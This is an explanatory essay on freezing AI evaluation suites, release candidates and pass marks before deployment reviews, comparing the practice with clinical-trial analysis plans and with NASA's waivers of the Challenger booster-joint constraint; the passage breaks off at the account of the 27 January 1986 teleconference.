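# Freezing evaluation suites and release criteria before a deployment review

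## What is fixed before a deployment review, and why the order matters

A deployment review is a meeting or procedure in which reviewers use test evidence to decide whether an organisation may release or use a system. Space agencies hold these reviews before a launch, and AI developers hold them before they release a new model to the public. The reviewers rarely test anything themselves. They compare other people's test results with written conditions.

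That comparison can mislead even when every test result is accurate. The released system may differ from the one the team tested, for example because an engineer repaired a fault in the last week. Or someone may have changed the conditions after the results came in, so that the system passes a standard set to fit its own score. Engineers guard against both by declaring a freeze, a point after which people may change the system, the tests or the conditions only through a recorded procedure. They have to freeze the system before the final tests, so that the results describe the system being released, and freeze the tests and conditions before anyone sees the results, so that the stated odds of a wrong decision still hold.

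### The four items

A team can freeze four things. The release candidate is the exact version proposed for release. The evaluation suite is the full set of tests, with their prompts, tools, grading rules and run settings. The specification is the written statement of how the system should behave, and the release criteria are the conditions, stated as pass marks or required findings, that must be met before release. These four depend on one another. A grader needs the specification to tell a failure from a success, and a pass mark of 95% is meaningless until the team has named the test it applies to.

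For an AI model each of these has more parts than the word suggests.

| Item | What the record has to pin down for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Release candidate | The weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), as one saved copy or "checkpoint"; the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation; the safeguards, such as filters on harmful requests; the tools the model can use; the way the provider serves it |
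| Evaluation suite | The test items and the wording of the prompts; the tools available during the test; the graders, whether an answer key, a person or another model with a scoring guide; the sampling settings, which govern how much randomness enters each answer; the number of runs per item |
| Specification | The version in force, and what counts as a failure under it |
| Release criteria | The pass marks; the decision rule that combines them; the number of attempts allowed; the treatment of runs that return nothing; the person or board that may grant an exception |

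Small details left unspecified can change scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns in its *Best Practice* (2026) guide that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, because they allow shorter inputs or store the weights at lower precision. It tells evaluators to record the provider, the reasoning effort and whether the safeguards were on. The scoring of unreadable replies can also affect results. Epstein (2026) left them out of the score in *AusClinBench*, a test of 28 AI models on Australian clinical rules. Counting them as wrong would have lowered one model's score from 82.2% to 81.0%, enough to make it fail if the pass mark had been 82%.

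The record should include the number of runs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. This happens even at "temperature zero", the setting that removes deliberate randomness, because computers round numbers differently depending on the order of the sums and which other requests they are processing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing AI agents in companies, therefore rejects single runs as a basis for release. It counts a test case as passed only if the agent succeeds in every one of three to five independent trials. It requires 100% of cases to pass for safety rules, and a threshold such as 95% for ordinary ones.

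The decision rule needs the same care. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) gives typical written criteria for an application built on a language model. They cover five measures, including at least 80% of tasks completed and at least 95% of safety tests passed. A program computes the verdict and can hold a build or roll it back. A team that looked at the average instead could release a system that scores 99% on four measures and 60% on safety, because the mean is above 91%. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for language models in high-stakes fields, prevents this by requiring a minimum on every dimension. It also treats stopping without release as a legitimate outcome, and the team documents that decision, the dimensions that failed and its diagnosis.

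### Configuration management

Keeping track of such items is called configuration management, a discipline much older than AI testing. NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook, which draws on the SAE/EIA-649 family of industry standards, divides it into five elements: planning, identification, change management, status accounting and verification. The international counterpart is ISO 10007 (ISO, 2017), a guideline that the International Organization for Standardization confirmed in 2023 and now lists for revision.

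A team can put an AI assistant's system prompt under change control. Identification means giving the prompt a unique label and deciding who has authority over changes to it. Once that authority approves a version, it becomes the baseline against which people judge every later proposal. If an engineer then wants to add a sentence telling the assistant to be more encouraging, the engineer writes a request, a board weighs the reasons and likely effects, and someone checks afterwards that the approved change and nothing else went in. In NASA's version of this process, the board's chair holds change authority for the project, and its members can make commitments on behalf of the teams they represent.

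Status accounting is the running record of which version is current, which changes are pending, and which permissions to depart from a requirement are open. For software, NASA's *SWE-083* requires the project manager to keep these records. An auditor compares the actual item with the record, and NASA's software handbook extends the check to code, documents and test cases. The handbook gives an example of an ordinary mistake that an audit catches, in which someone updates a component but forgets to update the version entry, and the next build combines parts that do not belong together.

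NASA classifies a change as major if it significantly affects matters such as safety, cost or compatibility, and as minor if it corrects documentation or processes without affecting whether parts remain interchangeable. This distinction is harder to apply to AI models. An engineer can often predict what a thicker bolt will do, but nobody can tell what an added sentence in a system prompt will do just by reading it, so the team has to rerun the tests to find out whether the change was minor.

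AI evaluation has no equally settled standard. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accompanied a voluntary draft guide in January 2026 and described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

### Exceptions and amendments

When a candidate misses a criterion and the organisation still wants to proceed, it can formally grant an exception or make an amendment. An exception, which engineers often call a waiver, is recorded permission to proceed without meeting the criterion. An amendment changes the criterion, the tests or the specification. NASA's handbook states that an authorised waiver leaves the baseline unchanged. The next candidate must therefore meet the original criterion unless an amendment has changed it.

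*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes how the team building a small Tamil language model made an exception to its own release criteria. The team fixed its rule for choosing a checkpoint before the pilot runs, then found that no checkpoint satisfied it. A group of late checkpoints failed only one of the questions about the model's identity. Each accepted a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma, the name of a Google model. The team waived that question and took the earliest checkpoint that met the rest of the rule, but still listed the question as a failure of the released model. It also published the waiver among five departures from its written plans, so readers who disagree with the choice can see what happened.

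Epstein's benchmark is an example of an amended criterion, though for a research verdict rather than a product release. In July 2026, before running any model, Epstein planned to test whether the leading model's accuracy was measurably above or below 90%. In September, after seeing the results, he raised the threshold to 95% because he considered a one-in-ten error rate too high for rules that decide a subsidy or a vaccine. He dates the change, explains it and points out that it made the verdict "models fail" easier to reach. In the latest version, the leading model scored 92.7%, with an uncertainty range of 87.1% to 96.0%. Both thresholds fall within that range, so the change did not decide the outcome. It could have, though, and the clinical reason he gave was already available in July.

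Problems arise when a team changes a requirement instead of granting an exception, or the reverse. A team that lowers a pass mark to fit a disappointing score is in effect granting an exception, but it records a pass. If a board waives the same requirement for every release, it has amended the requirement without debating the new standard. When an AI developer lists exceptions in a released model's system card, the document that reports its tests and safety findings, the public can sometimes check which of these happened.

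### Identifying a frozen item

A freeze is of little use if people cannot tell whether an item has changed since. The usual way to check a file is to compute its hash, a short string derived from the file's whole content. SHA-256, a common method, produces a string of 64 characters, and any edit to the file changes that string. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If two people compute the same hash from their copies, they can be confident that the copies are identical, however large the files are.

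A hash is awkward to cite, so teams add a version tag, a readable name for one saved state of the files. The International Network recommends version tags in the form 1.0.0. The first number marks a significant change to the test design, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix.

Before any data existed for *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) froze the predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts. He wrote the SHA-256 hash of the content into the file's header and tagged that version in git, the standard version-control program. An automatic check recomputes the hash at every later change and blocks the change if even one character of the frozen content differs. When Zhang finds a real flaw, he leaves the old file alone and issues a new version with its own hash and tag. He notes the deviation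 with any results obtained under the new version.

A matching hash proves that nobody altered the file, but the file may have been wrong to begin with. Someone with full control of the files could also edit them, recompute the hash and move the tag, which is a reason to deposit the hash with an outsider. Outside testers who reach a model over the internet cannot hash its weights. After every call, Zhang's program compares the model name that the provider returns with the expected name, and stops if they differ. This catches a replaced model but would miss a change that the provider made under the same name.

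### What a late change does to the odds

Suppose an AI assistant reads web pages, and the specification forbids it to obey instructions hidden in them. The release criterion allows at most 2 failures in 100 independent runs. Unknown to the team, the assistant's true failure rate is 5%. Chance alone will sometimes carry it through, and the binomial formula gives the odds. The probability of exactly *k* failures is

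$$P(k)=\binom{100}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{100-k}$$

where the first factor counts the ways to place *k* failures among 100 runs. The assistant passes with 0, 1 or 2 failures:

- P(0) = 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.0059
- P(1) = 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.0312
- P(2) = 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95⁹⁸ = 0.0812

The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 failures sum to 0.118, so the bad assistant passes by luck 11.8% of the time. The probability of exactly 3 failures is 161,700 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁹⁷, or 0.1396. If the team would decide that 3 is close enough after seeing that result, the bad assistant passes 25.8% of the time.

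A mark of 3 is acceptable in itself, and good models pass more often under it. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% passes 92.1% of the time under a mark of 2 and 98.2% under a mark of 3. A team that chose 3 beforehand would have knowingly accepted a 25.8% risk. If a team moves from 2 to 3 afterwards, it reports an 11.8% risk when the actual risk is more than twice that. It is also unclear how far such a team would have raised the mark. If it would also have accepted 4 failures, the risk is 43.6%.

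Repeating the test does even more damage. Suppose the team can run the whole test up to five times, independently, and count the first pass. The assistant fails a single attempt with probability 0.882 and all five with probability 0.882⁵ = 0.533, so it gets through 46.7% of the time with the same pass mark. Medical researchers who look repeatedly at accumulating trial data raise their false-alarm rate in the same way. A plan can allow for repeated attempts if it states their number in advance. With five attempts, the team would have to pass the assistant only on an attempt with zero failures to keep the total risk below 11.8%. The total risk would then be 2.9%, and a model with a true failure rate of 1% would still get through about 90% of the time.

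This assumes the attempts are independent, which AI tests often are not. If the five attempts are checkpoints from one training process, or reruns on the same 100 prompts, their results will tend to agree. Pollanen (2026) notes in *The Price of Correlated Tests* that the "at least one passes" formula then gives an upper bound. The true figure is between 11.8%, if all five attempts always agree, and 46.7%, if they are independent.

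By contrast, correlation among the 100 runs within one attempt raises the risk of wrongly passing the assistant. Suppose the team runs 20 prompts five times each, and the assistant always fails or always passes on a given prompt. Failures then come in fives, so the total stays at 2 or below only if the assistant passes on all 20 prompts. The chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or 35.8%, three times the risk calculated for independent runs, although the report still shows 100 runs. NIST addressed the general problem in AI 800-3 (February 2026). Using data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, it found that a more elaborate statistical model often measured the uncertainty of scores more precisely than current techniques.

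The 11.8% is also easy to misread as the chance that a model that passed is bad, which depends on how many of the models tested are bad. Suppose nine candidates in ten are bad and fail 5% of the time, while the tenth is good and fails 1% of the time. Then 46% of the models that pass under a mark of 2 are good, and only 30% are under a mark of 3. Pollanen works through a case with 500 checkpoints, of which 10 are acceptable, and 12 benchmarks that a model must all pass. If the benchmarks' errors are as correlated as the team in his example assumed, 94% of the checkpoints that pass are acceptable. If the underlying correlation, which the team never measured, is twice as high, 62% are. All of these figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured in real release procedures.

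Stricter criteria can lead a team to reject most good models. In another of Pollanen's configurations, a team that wants 99% of cleared models to be acceptable needs 8 tests if the tests are independent and 5,182 if they are strongly correlated. With 5,182 tests, the procedure rejects more than nine in ten good models. Pollanen argues that a team that can't reach its target should explicitly accept a lower standard, not pretend that passing every test meets the target.

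### The cost of a freeze, and when to declare it

Freezing a test suite also freezes any errors in it. Epstein's answer key for one question came from a 2017 review, although the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Until he corrected the key, the benchmark marked 19 of 28 models wrong for giving the current answer. Such errors are common enough in test suites that any freeze needs a procedure for correcting them.

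A strict freeze also makes it harder to fix the product. If a tester finds a hole in a safeguard a week before the review, the team must either ship with the known hole or change the candidate and repeat the tests. The more work it takes to repeat the tests, the stronger the temptation to ship with the hole, or to make the change and skip the tests. Change control eases the dilemma because it permits the fix and requires only a record and a new test, but the team still has to find time for them.

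Another objection, particular to AI, is that evaluators who freeze their prompts before trying them on the new model may miss what it can do. A prompt that suits one model may make another perform poorly, and in a test for a dangerous capability, poor performance looks like safety. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science addresses this by splitting the test items. Evaluators use a handful for exploration, typically 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final reported run, without looking at those final items while they tune. They then freeze the prompts and settings after tuning and before the final run. I find no reason to think this has much of a drawback beyond requiring extra test items, which can be a real burden when tests are rare and expensive.

 

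A team can freeze parts of its review plan at any point from the start of development to the eve of the review. At the start, it can already fix the specification and say in words which harms would block a release. NASA similarly baselines a system's required performance, and how it will be verified, at an early definition review, long before it baselines the detailed design. At this stage the team has no results to protect, but it also doesn't know what scores are achievable, so any numerical pass marks are partly guesses.

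Pilot runs provide the data needed to set thresholds. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* based its thresholds on internal use of the product before the formal four-week evaluation began. A natural time to freeze the suite, the pass marks and the number of attempts is therefore after the pilots and before the first test of the actual candidate. The International Network's account of preregistration, which means committing to a research plan before collecting data, has the same timing. Evaluators approve the experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they start setting up the model for testing.

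A team freezes the candidate next. The Agaram team froze its chosen checkpoint before generating any replies to a set of sealed prompts, so those replies could not influence the choice of checkpoint. If the weights, system prompt or safeguards change after the freeze, some results no longer describe the candidate, and a team has to decide which tests to repeat.

NASA sets its last baseline, the as-deployed baseline, at the operational readiness review, when the documents should include every change and the design should be ready for flight. A freeze declared only then ensures that the reviewers judge the version that goes into use. But it comes too late to protect the pass marks, because by then the people who could change them have already read the scores.

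## Clinical trials: writing the analysis plan before seeing the results

In a typical trial of a new medicine, some patients take the drug and others take a placebo or an existing treatment. To keep the results from influencing the criteria for success, the people who write the analysis plan should not learn which patients took which until the plan is final. The main guideline for this is ICH E9, which regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States wrote through a body then called the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it in *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials; Availability* (1998). The guideline does not bind companies, which may use another approach that satisfies the law.

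### From the protocol to unblinding

Suppose a company tests a blood-pressure tablet. Before the trial begins, it writes a protocol that sets out the design and names a primary outcome, the result that will decide whether the drug worked. E9 requires a precise definition of this outcome. "Mortality" is too vague because researchers could compare either the share of patients alive on a fixed date or survival times over the whole trial. The company might choose the share of patients whose diastolic pressure, the lower of the two readings, is below 90 after 12 weeks. If it could choose the cut-off after seeing the results, it might pick 88 because the drug looked better at that level.

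The company also enters the primary outcome in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The register keeps dated versions of each entry, so outsiders can see whether the company edited it later.

The company then randomly assigns patients to the tablet or the placebo. In a double-blind trial, the two look alike, and neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know who takes which. While the trial is running, the company's statistician can finish a second document, the statistical analysis plan. It covers details that the protocol leaves out, such as how to count a patient who misses the 12-week visit.

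After the last measurement on the last patient, staff check the data without the treatment codes, a step that E9 calls the blind review. A statistician may find a diastolic reading of 190 and must decide whether it is a typing error. If she knew that the patient had taken the drug, she would also know that deleting the reading would help the company. Data managers then lock the database, so nobody can edit the records without formally reopening them. The company unblinds the trial, by matching patients to treatments, only after the lock. It records when it finalised the plan and when it broke the blind.

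Blinding can fail during a trial, for instance when a side effect reveals who is taking the drug or someone opens the wrong file. ACRO and TransCelerate's *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), a guide from two industry associations, recommends documenting every unblinding, including accidental ones, and assessing its effect on the results.

### Who may change the plan, and until when

The company may amend the protocol during the trial if the responsible staff, including the trial statistician, approve. A change to the main features of the analysis needs a formal protocol amendment, while smaller changes go into the analysis plan. Both kinds of change must be made before the blind is broken. Under E9, redefining the primary outcome after that is almost always unacceptable. Staff who have seen interim results by treatment group may not take part in the blind review or revise the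 analysis plan, even though the trial is still blind for everyone else.

Researchers can still run new analyses after unblinding, but they have to label them. E9 treats only analyses in the protocol or its amendments as confirmatory, meaning they can serve as firm evidence for a claim. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) requires the trial report to state whether each analysis was specified in advance, introduced while the trial was still blinded, or performed post hoc. Epstein's late change of threshold would be labeled post hoc.

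The addendum also closes a gap in the original guideline, which let two statisticians agree on the primary outcome and still measure different effects. In the blood-pressure trial, some patients will start a second medicine because their pressure stays high. One statistician uses their 12-week readings anyway, which measures the effect of prescribing the tablet in ordinary practice. Another estimates what the readings would have been without the second medicine, which measures the effect of the tablet alone. If more patients in the placebo group needed the second medicine, the tablet will probably look better under the second method. The company therefore has to specify in advance which effect it will estimate, called the "estimand", and changing it later usually requires a protocol amendment.

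### Does fixing the outcome change the results?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease in adults, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. They included every such trial that had direct costs above $500,000 a year and had published its main results. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

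Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier researchers measured many outcomes and reported the most successful one as the main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one showed a significant benefit. Without a declared primary outcome, researchers might have been able to report a success in almost half of the later trials.

The comparison cannot establish that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Registration and date of publication coincide perfectly in their sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could equally be responsible. They examined several candidates:

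- Later trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, which is a harder test. But the share using placebos barely changed, from 60% to 64%.
- Companies might have had less influence. But 23 of the 25 later trials had industry money or donated medicines, and that influence should push towards positive results.
- Researchers might have run out of promising drugs. But nearly all the trials tested treatments that had already been studied.
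- Ordinary heart care improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule this out.
- The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. This could also have made the trials stricter.

The kind of primary outcome also changed, but this does not account for the drop. By a rough sorting, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a measurement such as weight, blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Such measurements are often easier to improve than survival. However, the other trials, which counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, also found fewer benefits over time, with 7 of 14 finding one before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

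Many of these trials also registered late. Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether a trial had registered before publication, a weaker condition than registering before enrolling the first patient. Eighteen of the 25 later trials list a start year before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. A blinded trial that registers late can still do so before anyone sees the results, but it is harder to be sure that it did.

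A low success rate is also not unusual for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) reviewed 120 of them, and 33 (28%) significantly favoured the tested treatment on the primary outcome. I think declaring outcomes in advance probably accounts for part of the drop Kaplan and Irvin found, but we can't tell from 55 trials how much.

### Who checks the published result against the plan?

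A registered outcome protects readers only if someone compares it with the published one. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked for a protocol dated before each trial began, and used the register entry if they found none. They searched the article for every planned outcome, and counted a change as correctly reported if the article declared it. Each trial took one to seven hours to check.

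They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. The articles also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, or 5.4 per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
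|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, online |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires articles to declare and explain any change of outcome. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that readers could compare the article with the protocol themselves. *JAMA* held that errors in a register were more a matter for the people who run it. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", since planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones.

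The *Annals* editors have a point, but CONSORT already lets researchers replace a poor outcome if they tell the reader, and the articles declared only 14% of the new outcomes. The *New England Journal* had a better record than its refusals suggest. Its articles correctly reported 27 of 28 planned primary outcomes, and 19 of its 22 trials had a public protocol written before the trial began. Most of its discrepancies were in secondary outcomes.

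Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any switch changed a trial's conclusion, so the 87% is a rate of undeclared changes, not of misleading results. They cite a 2015 review of earlier studies for the effect on conclusions. In the eight of those studies that examined whether switching affected statistical significance, it favoured significant outcomes in about half of the trials.

### Planned looks at the data

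A trial can run for years, and if the drug is saving lives, it is wrong to keep giving half the patients a placebo. Companies therefore want to look at the results early, but each look gives a useless drug another chance to appear effective.

Suppose the drug does nothing, and the researchers look after each fifth of the data. At each look they compute a standardised difference between the two groups, Z, and declare success if it lies more than 1.96 from zero. This happens by chance 5% of the time in a single look. If X₁ to X₅ are the standardised differences in the five separate batches, the value at look *k* is

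$$Z_k=\frac{X_1+X_2+\dots+X_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Five looks at the data, each tested at the 5% level, produce at least one false success 14.2% of the time, nearly three times the stated rate. The figure would be 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% if the looks were independent, but each look reuses the earlier data, so the test statistics are correlated. The correlation between looks *j* and *k*, with *j* the earlier, is √(*j*/*k*), or 0.89 between the fourth and the fifth.

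A group-sequential design brings the rate back to 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Of the two common sets of boundaries, Pocock's uses the same stricter threshold every time, while O'Brien and Fleming's is extremely strict at first and relaxes towards the end. The table gives the value that the trial's p-value must fall below at each look. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing.

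| Look | Share of data | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall false-positive rate | | 14.2% | 5% | 5% |

The early looks make the final test harder to pass. A trial that ends with a p-value of 0.03 would have succeeded if nobody had looked earlier. It still succeeds under O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries, but fails under Pocock's.

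The company has to choose between the two boundaries beforehand. If the third look gives a p-value of 0.012, the company can stop and claim success under Pocock's boundary but must continue under O'Brien and Fleming's. Either choice is valid if the protocol names it. A company that picks Pocock's after seeing the 0.012 has a false-positive rate above 5%, because it could have picked the other with different data. Statisticians can calculate the error rate of a planned change because the plan states what the company would do under every result. For an improvised change, they would need to know what the company would have done with different data, and there is no record of that.

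ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline released for public comment that June, extends this to other planned changes, such as enlarging the trial or dropping one of two doses. It does not cover unplanned changes, even those proposed by an independent committee. According to the draft, enlarging a trial based on its interim results can more than double the false-positive rate if the final analysis ignores the change. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies objected to the extra justification the draft requires for such designs.

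Many trials have a futility rule, under which they stop if the drug is unlikely to succeed. The ICH draft also recommends making this rule nonbinding. Statisticians then set the success boundaries as if the futility rule did not exist, so the committee can override it without raising the false-positive rate. If they instead relax the success boundaries because some trials will stop for futility, one override invalidates the stated rate. An AI developer could similarly plan for exceptions by deciding beforehand which release criteria a board may waive without weakening the evidence from the rest.

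### Where AI testing differs

The most important safeguard in a drug trial with two groups is the treatment code, which conceals which group is doing better. An AI developer cannot copy this. A release test often has one candidate and a pass mark, so the first graded answers already show how the candidate is doing. A developer can reduce grading bias by hiding from human graders which model wrote an answer, but the people who set the pass marks can still read the totals. An outside tester would have to hold back the scores until the criteria were final.

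The developer also sees interim results, because its engineers test checkpoints throughout training and use the results to change the product. In many large drug trials, by contrast, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the interim results and tells the investigators only whether to continue, stop or modify the trial. E9 justifies this secrecy on the grounds that staff who know the results may change their attitudes and, for instance, recruit different patients.

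Retraining a model after a failed test also breaks the statistics, because group-sequential boundaries assume that all the data concern the same drug. The next result concerns a different model, so the repeated attempts in the binomial example are a closer comparison. Under E9, even a company that reformulates a drug only to make it look like the comparison treatment may have to show that the body absorbs it in the same way. AI developers do have the advantage that they can replace a spoiled test quickly. The Women's Health Study began in 1991 and published its results in 2005, whereas a team that has spoiled an AI test by looking too early can often write new items and run them within weeks.

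Errors also tend to bias safety reviews differently from most drug trials, which try to show a difference between treatments. Careless work tends to hide that difference, which counts against the company. A release criterion for safety often requires the new model to be no worse than the old one. The equivalent drug trial is called a noninferiority trial, and E9 warns that flaws in such trials tend to favour the conclusion that the two treatments are alike. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers 2% of the time and the new one 6%, and the criterion allows an increase of 3 percentage points. The new model should fail because the increase is 4 points. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, however, the measured rates are 1% and 3%, and the new model passes. Fixing the 3-point margin in advance, as E9 requires, would not prevent this error, so the team also has to test the grader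 on answers known to be harmful before it freezes the suite.

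## The Space Shuttle: flight rules and the waivers granted against them

Drug companies can hide trial results from the people who write the success criteria, but NASA could not do this with the Space Shuttle. After each flight, engineers took apart the recovered boosters and saw the damage, and managers then decided whether the same design could fly again, often within weeks. On 28 January 1986, a joint in Challenger's right booster failed, and the Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch with seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes how NASA had documented the joint's faults for years and kept granting permission to fly with them.

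### How NASA fixed its criteria

NASA graded components by what would happen if they failed. Criticality 1 meant the loss of the crew or vehicle, Criticality 2 the loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 anything less. An added R, for "redundant", marked a component with a backup. Under a 1977 requirement, most systems had to be fail-safe, meaning the Shuttle could suffer one failure and still end the mission successfully. Criticality 1 components could not meet this requirement, so engineers entered each one on the Critical Items List with a written reason for keeping it, and the programme had to grant a waiver before it could fly.

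The Launch Commit Criteria covered conditions on launch day. Some criteria were only advisory. For example, if the sea was too rough for the ships that recovered the spent boosters, managers had to discuss it but could still launch.

Before each mission, managers also held flight readiness reviews at four levels:

- At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Morton Thiokol did this for the boosters.
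- At Level III, NASA's project managers reviewed the certificates. Lawrence Mulloy, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, was responsible for the boosters.
- At Level II, the project managers certified their parts to Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager in Houston.
- At Level I, Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, chaired the final review about two weeks before launch.

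### A seal without a dependable backup

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. A layer of putty and two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside at each "field joint", where two segments met. In 1977 engineers pressurized a case with water and found that the joint opened, when they had expected it to close. The gap could leave the second ring unable to seal against the metal. That October, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable.

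NASA nevertheless listed the joint as Criticality 1R in 1980, acknowledging in the entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure passed 40% of its maximum. After more tests, Marshall changed the rating to Criticality 1 on 17 December 1982. The joint no longer counted as fail-safe, so the programme needed a waiver to keep flying it. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, seven days before the next launch. Officials processed it outside the board that normally controlled changes to requirements, although the board's representatives also signed it. Aldrich and a colleague told the Rogers Commission that NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection between the two.

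Few managers changed their view of the joint. Glynn Lunney, who ran the programme when it granted the waiver, testified that he had expected the second ring to work except when the parts' dimensions combined badly. The waiver did not mention this condition. Marshall's problem reports kept listing the joint as 1R, and the Rogers Commission found the same error in the system five weeks after the accident.

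### How the accepted damage grew

The designers expected no hot gas to touch the rings. The table shows what engineers found after four flights, including damage at the nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle meets the motor.

| Flight | Damage | Grounds for flying again |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a first ring | Nobody raised it at the next Level I review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Engineers calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches, and a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had sealed in the laboratory |
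| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot passed the first rings in both boosters, and heat reached a second ring | "Acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches lost from a first ring in a nozzle joint, against a forecast maximum of 0.070 | Engineers blamed the leak test before launch and raised its pressure |

The Commission suggested to Mulloy that his criteria for flight had risen with the damage, and he agreed for the case where the first ring had failed to seal. His managers were doing what the team in the binomial example does when it moves the pass mark from 2 failures to 3. In 1984 they relied on a margin of five thousandths of an inch. A year later they cited redundancy, although NASA had needed the 1983 waiver because it could not count on the second ring.

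The leak test may have made matters worse. NASA had raised the test pressure on the field joints in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, because at low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. The Commission's flight table lists field-joint damage on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen, which were all tested at 200 pounds. NASA also changed the type of putty and reused more casings in those years, so the pressure may not be the only cause. Thiokol's engineers and Mulloy knew of this side effect but kept the higher pressure to be sure the test caught a bad ring.

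### A launch constraint waived six times

After the damage on 51-B, Mulloy and Marshall's problem committee imposed a launch constraint in July 1985. Under Marshall's definition, a launch constraint blocked launches until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He described a weaker test to the Rogers Commission, which was whether recent damage was within past experience and the earlier analysis still held. Under that test, a problem could recur on every flight without blocking the next one, as long as it got no worse.

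The constraint applied to the nozzle joint but not to the field joint, which later failed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why Marshall still trusted its erosion forecasts for the field joint after a forecast for the nozzle joint had proved so wrong. Mulloy replied that Marshall had blamed the nozzle joint's problem on a weak leak test, and that the field joints already underwent the stronger test.

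NASA required project offices to report launch constraints to Level II. Marshall did not report this one, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or its waivers. The same manager had imposed the constraint, judged whether each flight met it, and granted the waivers.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in the tracking system. A commissioner later asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, why he wanted to close a problem that his team was still trying to fix. He answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Challenger launched five days later with no open constraint on record and no waiver.

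### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for the night before the launch was in the low twenties Fahrenheit, about -6°C. The coldest earlier launch was 51-C, with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C). In flight, the rings had to seal within a fraction of a second. In a 1985 bench test, Thiokol squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes.

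The Rogers Commission reconstructed the evening from testimony:

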